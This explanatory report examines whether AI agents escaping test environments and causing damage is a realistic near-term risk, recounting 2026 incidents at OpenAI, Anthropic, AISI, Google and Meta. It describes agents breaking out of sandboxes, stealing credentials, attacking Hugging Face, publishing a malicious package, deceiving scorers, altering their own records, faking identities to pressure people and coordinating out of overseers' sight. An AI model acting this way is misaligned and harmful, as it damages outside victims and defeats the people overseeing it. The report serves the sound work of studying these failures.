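# Is a misaligned AI system escaping its test environment and causing damage a realistic near-term risk?

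## What the question means and how it arose

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as a command line or a web browser. For example, an agent asked to repair a faulty program will read the code, change it, run the program and try again if the fault remains. Companies test agents before release, and some tests measure how well an agent can break into other computers. The testers intend the agents to act only inside a closed environment. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported or confirmed cases in which agents had acted outside it. Agents had entered the systems of real companies, and in the AISI case an agent had tried to trick real people into accepting malicious code.

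A model is misaligned when it acts against what its developers or users intend, including unstated limits they would expect it to respect. People disagree about whether the agents in these cases were misaligned or mostly followed instructions in badly built tests, and about how much worse such an episode could get over the next few years. Both disagreements depend on how the tests work.

### How the tests work

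Engineers call the closed environment a sandbox, and it should keep an agent's actions from reaching other systems. In its technical report on the largest of the 2026 incidents, OpenAI described one such setup. Each test run had its own software container with a command line, a browser and a way of installing packages, and OpenAI controlled the network connection separately. An agent could not reach the public internet, so it had to request software from an internal service that kept approved copies. The sandbox therefore had a connection to a system outside it from the start. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, quotes Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, who argues that an environment with such a connection was never truly sealed. Nuclear plants, whose systems Khlaaf once audited, often physically disconnect those systems from the internet.

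An agent in a sandbox is usually undergoing a capability evaluation, which tests the most a model can do. OpenAI's agents were working on ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. A common format is the capture-the-flag task, taken from human hacking competitions, in which the contestant has to break into a deliberately vulnerable system and retrieve a short piece of hidden text, the flag. In one example from Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company's model Claude played an employee of a made-up firm and attacked that firm's internal systems.

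Released models come with cyber safeguards, the filters and instructions that stop them from carrying out cyberattacks. If a customer asks a model to break into a named company's systems, the model should refuse or the filters should block the request. Testers often switch the filters off for a capability evaluation because they want to learn what the model can do without them. Anthropic acknowledged that this is safe only if the test environment contains the model. Even without the filters, the Claude models in Anthropic's incidents still had their safety training.

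That training relies partly on reinforcement learning, as does much of what makes agents capable. Reinforcement learning strengthens the behaviour that earns a model a high score. The score stands in for what the designers want, and reward hacking means getting a high score in a way they did not intend. For example, a programming agent that earns points when all its tests pass can delete the failing tests and leave the program broken. Anthropic saw such deletions while training Claude Mythos Preview, a model it made available to selected users in April 2026.

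Many current models also write out their reasoning before they act, in text called the chain of thought. In the system card (a published safety report) for its o1 models, OpenAI (2024) described a user who asked for more references for brownie recipes. The model wrote in its reasoning that it could not look up real web addresses and should produce plausible ones, and its answer then listed pages that did not exist. Without the chain of thought, the invention would have looked like an honest error. But the chain of thought can be incomplete. In a few training episodes of Mythos Preview, Anthropic found internal signs that the model was working out how a grader would score it, while its written reasoning did not mention this.

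### Three ways out

The word "escape" covers any case in which a model under test or in training acts on systems outside the intended environment. This broad usage includes very different failures. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, founding chief executive of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, objects to people lumping them together.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of their sandboxes by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in an internal software service, then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) puts the number of agents involved at about 1,200, each in a separate sandbox.

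Someone can leave a test environment connected to the internet by mistake. Anthropic told Claude in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the machines online, so Claude could reach the internet without having to get past any barrier.

Testers can also give agents internet access on purpose. AISI did this so that its agents could download tools, as a human attacker would. Its *Incident Report* (2026) states clearly that no agent escaped its sandbox.

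Each route is evidence of something different. A break-out shows that a model can defeat a barrier and will do so in pursuit of a score. An open connection shows how an agent behaves once it is outside, but not whether it can or would defeat a barrier. Deliberate access mainly tests whether the agent respects limits that nobody wrote down in full, so its instructions matter a good deal. According to OpenAI (2026), the prompt in the UK test named the networks that the agents were allowed to attack and several systems that they were not, but gave no rules for using the internet. Anthropic's prompts set no limits on where Claude could look for the flag, and gave it a false reason to think that any website it reached was part of the exercise.

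Martin sees one failure behind all of these cases, which is that nobody was monitoring the agents as they worked.

### Harm in pursuit of a task

In popular accounts, an escaping AI usually has plans of its own and flees to carry them out or to avoid deletion. A system like that would probably try to copy itself elsewhere. To do so, it would need its weights (the very large set of numbers that make up a trained model) and a computer to run them on.

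In the 2026 incidents, by contrast, AISI concluded that its agents acted to complete their assigned task. In a September 2026 assessment of four incidents, Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned exercise, and its July account of the first three reported no attempt by Claude to copy itself out. These findings come from the organisations whose own tests went wrong, and they rest partly on chains of thought. Anthropic said in September that its July account had relied too heavily on Claude's statements about what it believed. Still, the agents' actions fit the findings, because even their elaborate break-ins kept returning to the search for the flag or the answers.

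Bruce Schneier, a writer on computer security, calls this "genie behavior" in Schneier (2026), *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, a fitting image of a wish granted too literally. Such behavior is still cause for concern. One Claude model went looking for money to get a phone number, which it needed to set up an email address and, with that, an account for publishing malicious software. The agent in the UK test invented false identities and, when someone publicly challenged its code, edited its earlier activity to look harmless. People fear that a machine with its own agenda would deceive them and gather resources, but these systems did so while carrying out ordinary assignments. Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026), in *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, had drawn a similar lesson in April, that control can fail without strong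 evidence of coherent hidden goals.

So the question of near-term risk is mainly about agents that do harm while pursuing the task they were given. An agent can cause damage without having independent aims or copying itself, though both affect how bad the worst outcomes could be.

### What "near-term" and "damage" cover

"Near-term" means the next one to three years, or roughly until the end of 2029. "Damage" means real loss to people outside the test, ranging from stolen passwords, copied or deleted data and the cost of cleaning up after an intrusion to the failure of services that people's lives depend on. Two American state laws give a rough marker for the high end. As Booth explains, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large AI companies to disclose a safety incident only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property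 damage. The known harm from the 2026 incidents is far below these thresholds.

The question has four parts. The first is whether an escape that causes damage can happen at all. This was settled in 2026 for damage at the low end, because it has happened. The second is how often it happens. The raw counts suggest opposite answers, since Anthropic's first review found six such runs among 141,006 and AISI found ten among 122. The third is how bad an escape could get, given that the agents so far have mostly been trying to get test answers. The fourth is whether the danger is growing as models become more capable or shrinking as developers improve their training and sandboxes. Someone who thinks escapes are rare and harmless today could still worry about 2028 if they expect the danger to grow.

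### From a boat race to a sandbox

People worried about confining AI before any system needed it. In 2002 the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky played a confined AI in text conversations with volunteers who acted as its guards, and he persuaded them to let it out. The exercise was meant to show that a human guard is a poor barrier against a much smarter AI. It assumed that the AI would want to escape.

Experiments with learning systems revealed a more mundane problem, which is that a system can score well without doing what its designers intended. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, describes an agent trained by reinforcement learning to play a boat-racing game called CoastRunners. The game awarded points for hitting targets along the course but none for progress towards the finish. The agent found a lagoon where it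 could circle endlessly, knocking over three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players. Clark and Amodei called this harmless and amusing in a video game, but warned that the same problem could lead to dangerous actions elsewhere.

Eight years later, a model exploited a loophole in the test equipment. While evaluating an early version of o1-preview, OpenAI gave it a capture-the-flag task whose target machine had failed to start because of a bug. The model searched the test network for the machine and found a management interface left exposed by a configuration error. It tried to repair the target, failed, and then used the interface to launch a new copy that printed the flag. OpenAI judged the behaviour benign and said that the security of its test system had never depended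 on the exposed layer. It also saw "key elements of instrumental convergence and power seeking", meaning that the model had acquired extra resources because they were useful for its assigned goal. The episode was a curiosity at the time, since OpenAI rated o1-preview a low cybersecurity risk and the model solved 2.5 percent of the professional-level challenges with twelve attempts at each.

Claude Mythos Preview was a far better hacker. According to Anthropic's April 2026 system card, a simulated user told an earlier version of the model to try to escape from a secured computer and send a message to the researcher in charge. The model gained broad internet access from a system that should have reached only a few services, and the researcher found out when an unexpected email from it arrived. The model then posted details of its method on several obscure but public websites, which nobody had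 asked it to do. Retellings tend to omit that the escape was requested; neither Booth nor Verma and Tkeshelashvili mention it. The model also did not escape Anthropic's control entirely, as it showed no ability to reach its own weights.

A less famous finding in the same document is the closer precedent for what followed. During training, without being asked to escape, the model sometimes got around network restrictions to download data that would let it take a shortcut on its task. It tried this in about 0.05 percent of episodes and succeeded in about 0.01 percent. Anthropic classed it as reward hacking.

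### The incidents of 2026

The public first heard of the problem on 16 July, when Hugging Face announced an unusually automated attack on its systems. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that its models were responsible. That led Anthropic to search its records, and further disclosures followed in August. Reuters reported Meta's admission in *Meta says AI hacked company after evaluation misconfiguration* (2026). Mann, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, cites a person familiar with the matter who said the model had also changed the victim's internal systems. Google confirmed its cases only in September, after a newspaper enquiry (Willison, 2026).

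The table below has more rows than there were separate testing failures, because one contractor, Irregular, built or ran the tests behind all four Anthropic incidents, the Google and Meta cases, and one of OpenAI's. The models, however, came from four developers. Willison's list also includes a May attack by OpenAI agents on RubyGems, a public library of software packages, and 20 incomplete visa applications that Anthropic's agents submitted through a US State Department form. OpenAI's chief strategy officer has also mentioned a "Medicare breach", after which the company increased its monitoring of training.

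| When | Developer or tester | Way out | Target | Known harm | Account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | Anthropic: early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Connection left open by mistake | Outside organisations | Unauthorised access | Anthropic |
| April–July | Anthropic: Claude Opus 4.7, four runs | Connection left open by mistake | Company with the same name as the fictional target | Credentials and user data taken, records deleted | Anthropic |
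| April–July | Anthropic: Claude Mythos 5 | Connection left open by mistake | PyPI, a public software library | Malicious package ran on 15 systems; entry to a security company's database | Anthropic |
| April–July | Anthropic: internal research model | Connection left open by mistake | Unrelated company | Unauthorised access, until the model stopped by itself | Anthropic |
| May | Google: Gemini | Internet reached during a test run by Irregular | Three companies | Unauthorised access; none beyond that, according to Google | Willison |
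| From May | OpenAI: agents in training | Web access granted for research tasks | Public wikis | Unauthorised edits, thousands of messages between agents | Willison |
| 8–13 July | OpenAI: internal research model and GPT-5.6 Sol | Broke out | Hugging Face and one other service | Parts of Hugging Face's live systems compromised, four private code repositories copied | OpenAI |
| 25–28 July | AISI: Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | Access granted on purpose | Open-source project, its maintainers and other outside services | None found; a maintainer refused the malicious code | AISI |
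| Reported 29 July | OpenAI: model under test by Irregular | Connection left open by mistake | Website with the same address as the fictional target | Credentials used; no impact found beyond the site's own data | OpenAI |
| Confirmed 5 August | Meta: Muse Spark 1.1 | Connection left open by mistake | Another company | Break-in; internal systems reportedly changed | Mann |

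## How OpenAI's agents left their test and broke into Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face took three days in July 2026, but OpenAI's agents had been finding ways around their restrictions since May. Two detailed accounts came out on 26 August. One is OpenAI's technical report, and the other is by Greenblatt, of the research group Redwood Research, and two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The three spent six days at OpenAI reviewing records of what the agents had done and written.

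### Notes in a software store

In May, OpenAI was training several research models that it did not plan to release. Many of the training tasks ran without internet access. Agents got their software from the internal service described earlier, which ran on Artifactory, a program made by JFrog.

Some of the tasks were impossible, although OpenAI had not meant them to be. On 8 May an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, which it could not open. After working on the problem for a long time, it attacked Artifactory to try to reach the internet. The attack failed but left a file in Artifactory.

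Four days later, another agent needed a missing file from a protein database. It reasoned that some other agent might have it, so it left a note in Artifactory asking for a copy, although its chain of thought shows that it did not expect much to come of this. From 13 May, other agents found such notes and added their own, and the notes grew into a message board. OpenAI had given the agents shared login details for Artifactory, so they could use the board without breaking into anything.

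By 26 May, agents had used information from the message board to help them find a flaw in Artifactory that let them reach the internet. That day, agents with some web access in an unrelated experiment found six Hugging Face login tokens that users had left exposed online. They used one to set up a relay on Hugging Face's site and reached other websites through it. OpenAI has found no connection between this and the July attack. But by the end of May, its agents had built a message board, got online without permission and used other people's Hugging Face credentials, and the July attack relied on all three methods.

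### Three warnings

People at OpenAI saw signs of trouble three times before the attack. In late May an internal team noticed an agent using the message board, along with cases of forbidden internet access, but the training runs continued.

On 26 June, agents working on ExploitGym, the security test described earlier, gained administrator rights over Artifactory and kept them for more than a week. The next day, a monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning on OpenAI's research network, which staff traced to the ExploitGym run. They also saw agents using Artifactory to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

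The agents' traffic then became so heavy that Artifactory went down late on 4 July. On 5 July responders found that someone had created an unauthorised account and installed add-on programs, which meant Artifactory was fully compromised. They took it offline, withdrew the agents' login details and blocked the flaw that had given the agents administrator rights. A clean copy went into service on 6 July, and OpenAI told JFrog about the flaw. The rebuild wiped the message board as a side effect. Security tests resumed on 7 July.

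This was probably the best chance to prevent the attack. The responders treated the episode as a security hole and quickly closed it, but did not ask why agents kept looking for holes. Less than two days after the clean copy came online, agents had found another way through it to the internet.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand what communication between agents meant, even though other staff had seen it in May and again in June. The company accepts that it should have responded faster to some early signals. It already had software that checked the chains of thought of many of its other agents, but was not running it on these tests.

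### A test the agents thought they could not pass

On 7 July OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, many of which would run for days. About 95 percent of those that later joined the attack were copies of an internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work well with other agents. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available but ran here without its usual cyber safeguards. The research model had been in training while the first message board existed, and OpenAI thinks what it learned there made a second board more likely.

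In each ExploitGym task, the agent must retrieve a flag using only a specified software flaw. On the evening of 8 July, an agent concluded that its assigned flaw could not lead to the flag. It had noticed that many other agents were using the same copy of Artifactory, so it left a message there asking for ideas. Nearly all the tasks that agents went on to discuss had never been solved by any OpenAI model.

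Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages on the board. OpenAI had not approved the board, which was supposed to be impossible because each agent was meant to work alone. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used it and had sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

According to Greenblatt, within four hours of the first message the agents had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, so any of them could cheat by producing the correct flag without exploiting anything. This would have earned full marks, because OpenAI's version of the scorer checked only whether the flag was correct. But the agents had read the published paper on ExploitGym and believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. Agents that had already seen their flag described themselves as "poisoned", because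 they expected the scorer to find the flag in their records and fail them.

From then on, much of the board worked on a problem that did not exist. Agents tried to swap the software they had to attack for an easier version and to interfere with the scoring. Some also altered their own records, although the investigators found only small and obvious tests of this, in about 7 percent of the transcripts.

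The agents became interested in Hugging Face because its datasets included records of other AI models attempting a similar test, and they hoped such records would show how the scorer worked. Some also suspected that part of the testing system ran on Hugging Face's servers, but the agents that one coordinator sent to look for a connection found none.

In its public disclosure of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) first said that the models had broken in to get the test solutions. Judging by the transcripts, this appears to have been the lesser motive. Greenblatt and the METR staff looked at 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour with the most new arrivals. Of these, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts. The scorer was the main motive for about 60 percent, and solutions or earlier attempts for about 30 percent.

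An AI model did this sorting, and the investigators did not have time to check it closely. The motives also overlap, since a record of an earlier attempt could reveal both a solution and something about the scorer. But most of the agents already had the correct flag, so it makes sense that they cared more about getting it accepted. Many had no clear idea how Hugging Face would help and joined hoping to find something useful to share.

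OpenAI reported that the attack did not improve the agents' scores, and that some agents were still attacking Hugging Face days after they had found a flag that would have passed.

### The break-in

By 9 July the agents had a base outside OpenAI. They had taken control of an application that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, was running on the open internet. Modal has confirmed that the agents did not compromise its own platform.

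On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face login tokens that their owners had left exposed in a public dataset, and posted them on the board. Agents spent the rest of the day trying to open accounts and asking for access to private datasets. They got into a few, but Hugging Face sometimes rejected them as bots.

Early on 11 July, the agent that had found the tokens uploaded a malicious dataset that made a Hugging Face server disclose internal information, including credentials. Another agent reproduced the result and posted it, and over the next few hours hundreds of agents left other projects to join in. At about 16:00 UTC, an agent ran its own commands on a Hugging Face server for the first time. Less than 13 hours later, the agents had administrator access to several of the company's server clusters. Greenblatt counted 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the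 attack began, and more than 90 percent of them took part.

By OpenAI's count, the agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers, gained full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also collected credentials for databases, cloud accounts, and Hugging Face's private network and staff messaging system, as well as dozens of keys to other companies' services. They copied private datasets and placed some of the material in public areas of Hugging Face's site, partly in encrypted form.

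GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers were already using, played a smaller part with its safeguards off. Its agents ran code on one of the servers and copied rows from a private dataset into a public one. The whole episode therefore can't be blamed on the main model. OpenAI first called that model a "pre-release model" and explained a week later that it was a research prototype never meant for release.

The agents had the means to do more harm than they did. One had a key that would have let it restart or delete running Hugging Face servers. It decided against doing so because of the ethical risks, but kept using stolen credentials. Another altered a private code repository and submitted the change under a harmless-sounding description, but the change never became part of Hugging Face's software. Hugging Face reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had found no evidence of tampering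 with its public models and datasets, and that its published software packages were clean. It was still checking whether the attack had affected customer or partner data.

In an update on 28 July, OpenAI reported that the agents had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services. The agents used one account to relay traffic and another to store data, and only read the contents of the other two. OpenAI had also found a few more such accounts from other tests.

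At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment. By early that morning, all eleven agents that an AI analysis identified as the attack's main coordinators had stopped. Greenblatt and the METR staff think an outside process probably ended the runs, but they could not find out what it was. The attack continued without the coordinators. According to OpenAI's timeline, the agents downloaded the four code repositories at 00:50 on 13 July. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents later that day.

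### How the agents worked together

The agents used the board to divide up the work. Some looked for security flaws and others for credentials, while a few mostly gave out assignments. The busiest coordinator in the early days had the same task as the agent that started the board, but a much larger budget, and it took over that agent's notes. While active, it issued about a tenth of all assignments. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received work traceable to it.

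Some experiments were likely to ruin the run of the agent that carried them out. For example, an agent could learn more about the scorer by finishing its task and leaving behind a program that reported what happened next, but that agent would gain nothing from the answer. The coordinator appointed recruiters to find agents with little budget left and persuade them to volunteer. One reluctant agent was told that it had no score left to lose and that its result would save hundreds of others, and its reasoning suggests that it agreed. Another got approval for an experiment on the condition that it accept "permadeath".

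The agents also interfered with one another by overwriting shared files and ignoring requests to pause. One announced a risky step and gave the others about 40 seconds to object. After an agent accidentally posted under another's name, some began signing their messages cryptographically, though at least one acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

In their reasoning, the agents called themselves a "swarm" and a "collective", but their activity was less orderly than those words suggest. They never found a general way to fool the scorer in the period that Greenblatt and the METR staff studied, and it is hard to tell how much of their coordination was useful. But sharing discoveries clearly mattered. One agent found a way to extract information from Hugging Face early on 11 July, and by the afternoon hundreds were building on it.

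The board also weakened the agents' restraint. OpenAI describes one agent that paused after reasoning that it should not harm real systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission and carried on.

Some agents refused. One saw on the board that others were breaking into Hugging Face, called this "clearly unethical" in its reasoning and stayed out. Some took destructive steps to stop the transfer of private data. Another agent suggested sending a polite email to the owner of a restricted dataset and asked the board for consent. A second agent vetoed this because it would mean manipulating a real person. The objection was odd because the same agent had apparently found the exposed Hugging Face tokens.

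Refusals like these were rare, and most agents that recognised the attack as out of bounds took part anyway. In about 1,300 transcripts, Greenblatt and the METR staff found three to six agents that had considered alerting a human, but none of them did.

### Detection and disclosure

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion first. Its security system uses language models to sort through warning signs, and it detected the attack from a combination of these signs. The agents had done most of their work over a weekend, and one of the company's fixes was to ensure that serious alerts reach staff within minutes on any day of the week.

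The staff then wanted to use AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions. They tried commercial models first, but the providers' safety filters blocked requests that contained real attack commands, so they switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model they could download and run on their own machines. By the time it disclosed the attack publicly on 16 July, Hugging Face had told law enforcement but did not know whose model was responsible.

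OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. OpenAI's agents were still running and were again attacking the company's own systems. On 19 July, agents built on a different internal model found key material that earlier agents had left in Artifactory and used it to regain administrator rights.

An alert about unusual activity went off at 12:03 UTC that day, and responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool, and took full control of a machine in the research network. At 17:34, agents also solved one of the test's challenges in the intended way, according to OpenAI's timeline. The clean-up included deleting 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data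 or its products.

At first nobody connected the alert with Hugging Face. On 20 July OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and they contacted Hugging Face. The company had already replaced two of the credentials after the break-in, and its investigation had found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server.

In its announcement of 21 July, ten days after its agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers, OpenAI credited its security team with discovering the activity internally. That was generous to the team, whose alert concerned the attack on OpenAI itself. By the time the alert led the team to Hugging Face, Hugging Face had already cut off the attackers and published an account of the attack.

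The first disclosure left much unexplained. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided questions about the incident at a media event on 23 July because the company was still investigating. OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date. On 29 July it agreed to give Greenblatt and the METR staff access.

### The limits of the outside investigation

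Most of the independent evidence about what the agents were thinking comes from that investigation, which was narrow in scope. OpenAI limited it to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the May training runs and the attack on OpenAI's systems after 13 July. Nearly all the data came from 7 July or later. The agreement also left out how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

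The investigators could not run the main model, because OpenAI had cut off access to it after the incident. They could read what its agents had written but could not test how it would have behaved with different instructions, for example. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, although the investigators said that any removal important to their conclusions was noted.

The six days were spread over three visits. After the second visit, OpenAI estimated that the roughly 285 transcripts it had provided covered only about 30 percent of the relevant activity. The final set of about 1,300 covered a little over 90 percent. The investigators didn't discover until the third visit that agents had altered some of their records.

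Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), far more than three people could read, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models they were investigating. These agents made mistakes, some of which went unnoticed for a while, and often adopted the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. In one case, the analysis did not make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. Greenblatt and the METR staff saw no sign that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied to them, but were not confident that they would have noticed.

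They took no payment from OpenAI but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of its models. They also acknowledged that, while drafting and editing, they had kept in mind that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in.

Despite these limits, the size of the message board and the order of events are fairly certain, because the investigators had the messages themselves and Hugging Face had independently detected the same intrusion. The agents' motives are less certain. The finding that agents rarely tried to deceive people, as opposed to automated checks, is even less certain, because it depends on a search by an AI model that had already described deceptive behaviour too favourably.

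## Claude and other models that reached real systems during tests

On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic began searching the records of its own security tests for similar incidents. It found signs that Claude had reached the internet, stopped all such tests the same day, and had identified three incidents by the next day. A fourth came to light in August. In the same few weeks, AISI and Meta reported that agents being tested had acted against real targets, and Google learned of three cases that it did not disclose until September.

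### The open connection

Irregular, the contractor for the Anthropic, Google and Meta tests, is an Israeli company that builds security tests for AI developers and sometimes runs them. Anthropic attributed the open connection in its tests to a misunderstanding with Irregular and wrote that neither company knew about it until the July search.

It is not entirely clear what the misunderstanding was. TechRepublic's *AI Security Test Targeted Real Companies After a Naming Error* describes the internet access as deliberate, to measure how well the models could attack. But Irregular told the Wall Street Journal that Google's model was not supposed to be able to get online, according to *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026). Sabin also cites a person familiar with the matter as saying that the AI companies and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and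 safeguards for the tests, which usually did have internet access. If that is right, Irregular may have thought it was providing an online test while Anthropic was telling Claude that the test was offline.

Irregular's engineers also gave a fictional target company a name that matched a real web address. TechRepublic reports that nobody caught the overlap because the real site was not widely known. An agent that could not find its target inside the test could therefore find a company with the right name on the internet.

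Anthropic said it would have helped if the two companies had checked every route to the internet before the tests began, watched the logs while the agents worked, and read more of the records afterwards. It also thought Claude might have treated real systems differently if it had been told in the prompt that it was online.

Several developers used the same contractor, so one set of mistakes affected models from all of them. The incidents are therefore weak evidence that test environments in general are poorly isolated. They are better evidence about how the models behave, since Claude, Google's Gemini and Meta's Muse Spark all broke into real systems when they had the same opportunity.

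### Four Claude models

The four Anthropic incidents took place over seven test runs. In each run, a single copy of Claude worked alone for about 10 to 34 hours.

Claude Opus 4.7 ran into the naming problem. In four separate runs of the same task, it had trouble reaching its simulated target, found the real company online and attacked it. It took credentials for the company's applications and infrastructure and got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In July Anthropic called this the most serious impact it had found, and in September it added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. In all four runs Opus 4.7 recognised in its reasoning that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason. In two of them it argued that the real company must be part of the exercise.

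An internal research model, about as capable as Claude Mythos 5, also failed to reach its target. It scanned roughly 9,000 other targets on the internet and broke into one company's public-facing application using basic, well-known techniques. At the start, the model had spent a long time testing whether the internet it could see was real, and had decided it was a complete replica. Later it noticed that the machine it had taken over was in a cloud account unrelated to the exercise. It concluded that the system was real and stopped without anyone telling it to. Its decision to stop may have been luck, because the model usually kept attacking when Anthropic re-ran it from points in the record.

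Claude Mythos 5 made the most extensive effort of these models. Anthropic offers it only by invitation, for defensive security work, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. During its test, the model found a fictional company's setup instructions for new developers, which required a package that did not exist on PyPI, the public software library. Claude decided to publish a malicious package under the missing name, expecting the fictional company's machines to install it.

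Claude thought it needed a phone number to open an account. It tried to pay for one using credentials for online payment services and looked for cryptocurrency, but neither worked. It then found a free email service, opened the account and published three versions of the package.

The package was online for about an hour before PyPI's automatic security systems removed it. In that time, 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One was a security company's scanner, which routinely installs new packages to check them for malware. Anthropic believes the scanner treated anything from PyPI as safe to install, which allowed the hidden code to send the company's credentials to Claude. Claude then used a leaked credential to get into the company's database. Claude did not know the company existed when it uploaded the package, and it took the scanners for scripted parts of the exercise.

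Opus 4.7 probably did more damage to its victim, yet Anthropic is most concerned about Mythos 5. One reason is the persistence just described, which the company thinks fell short of good behaviour whatever the model believed about its surroundings. Also, while Opus 4.7 attacked one company it had chosen, Mythos 5 put a harmful package on PyPI, so the number of victims depended on who installed it and how quickly PyPI reacted.

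According to Anthropic, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 being tested in January broke into third parties' systems after it was unable to abort its task. A working way to give up might have prevented this, but Anthropic has not yet studied the incident as closely as the other three. Its preliminary view is that this one was no more severe.

The January incident went unnoticed for about seven months. The other three incidents included runs from as early as April, some of which went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic first used AI agents to search the records, but they missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff found these while gathering material for METR, which had agreed to review the incidents independently. A much wider search afterwards found nothing else as serious.

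None of the three affected organisations had reported a problem before Anthropic began contacting them on 27 July, and the two it reached first had not detected anything. Anthropic has since notified everyone affected. METR's review of Anthropic is broader than the six days it spent at OpenAI. It will last an initial eight weeks and cover transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees can share confidential information with METR.

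### The UK test

AISI gave its agents internet access on purpose, and its case involved real people as well as computers. The institute was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for security exercises. It did 122 runs across seven models, including 43 with Mythos 5 and 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol.

Between 25 and 28 July, agents in 10 of the runs took actions on the live internet that went beyond the test. AISI catalogued 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 across nine runs and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol in a single run. Most of the 19 were part of one sustained effort by one Mythos 5 agent.

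That agent was trying to get malicious code into an open-source project on GitHub, a code-sharing site. It researched the project's maintainers, the people who decide which changes to accept, and submitted a change containing the code. It then invented several people and used their accounts to press a maintainer to approve the change. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the agent disguised what it had done and considered continuing under a new identity.

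It also tried to bypass the maintainers. It used an online file-transfer service to send messages and files to real people, trying to get them or their AI coding assistants to run the code. It left instructions for other AI systems to find and follow. AISI had never seen a model try to manipulate real people in this way.

The runs were supposed to be independent, but one agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with others on the same challenge. It explained how to reuse the accounts and files it had left behind, and later agents found and used them. Many more of OpenAI's agents had done much the same on their message board earlier that month.

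A mistake in the prompt may explain part of this behaviour. In a number of runs, it led the agents to believe that no solution existed within the rules, much as OpenAI's agents believed they could not pass ExploitGym honestly. The mistake cannot be the whole explanation, because in some runs the agent had the instructions it needed to solve the task as intended and still behaved the same way. Nobody had told the agents not to manipulate people, since AISI had not thought models with safety training needed that instruction.

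The attack failed because people were careful. A maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it only inside an isolated environment built for the purpose. AISI wrote that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance, with no technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent.

The activity ended after a security alert on the morning of 28 July. The agent had been using Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, to get past some of GitHub's restrictions, and AISI's security team noticed data leaving through it. Staff began reviewing the run within minutes, found the malicious submission, and stopped every run within an hour of the alert. The alert came from general monitoring of AISI's systems. Nobody was watching the test itself, so the activity could go on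 for up to three days.

AISI reported in August that it had found no real-world harm, and repeated this in October (AISI, 2026). It acknowledged that some actions had a limited effect in contained circumstances. Its staff had to work with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind and to warn users the agents had contacted. Open internet access was standard in AISI's security tests at the time but no longer is, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

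In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the episode in simulation for AISI. Mythos 5 often attacked again, as did several other models, which makes the episode hard to dismiss as a one-off.

### Meta, Google and other companies

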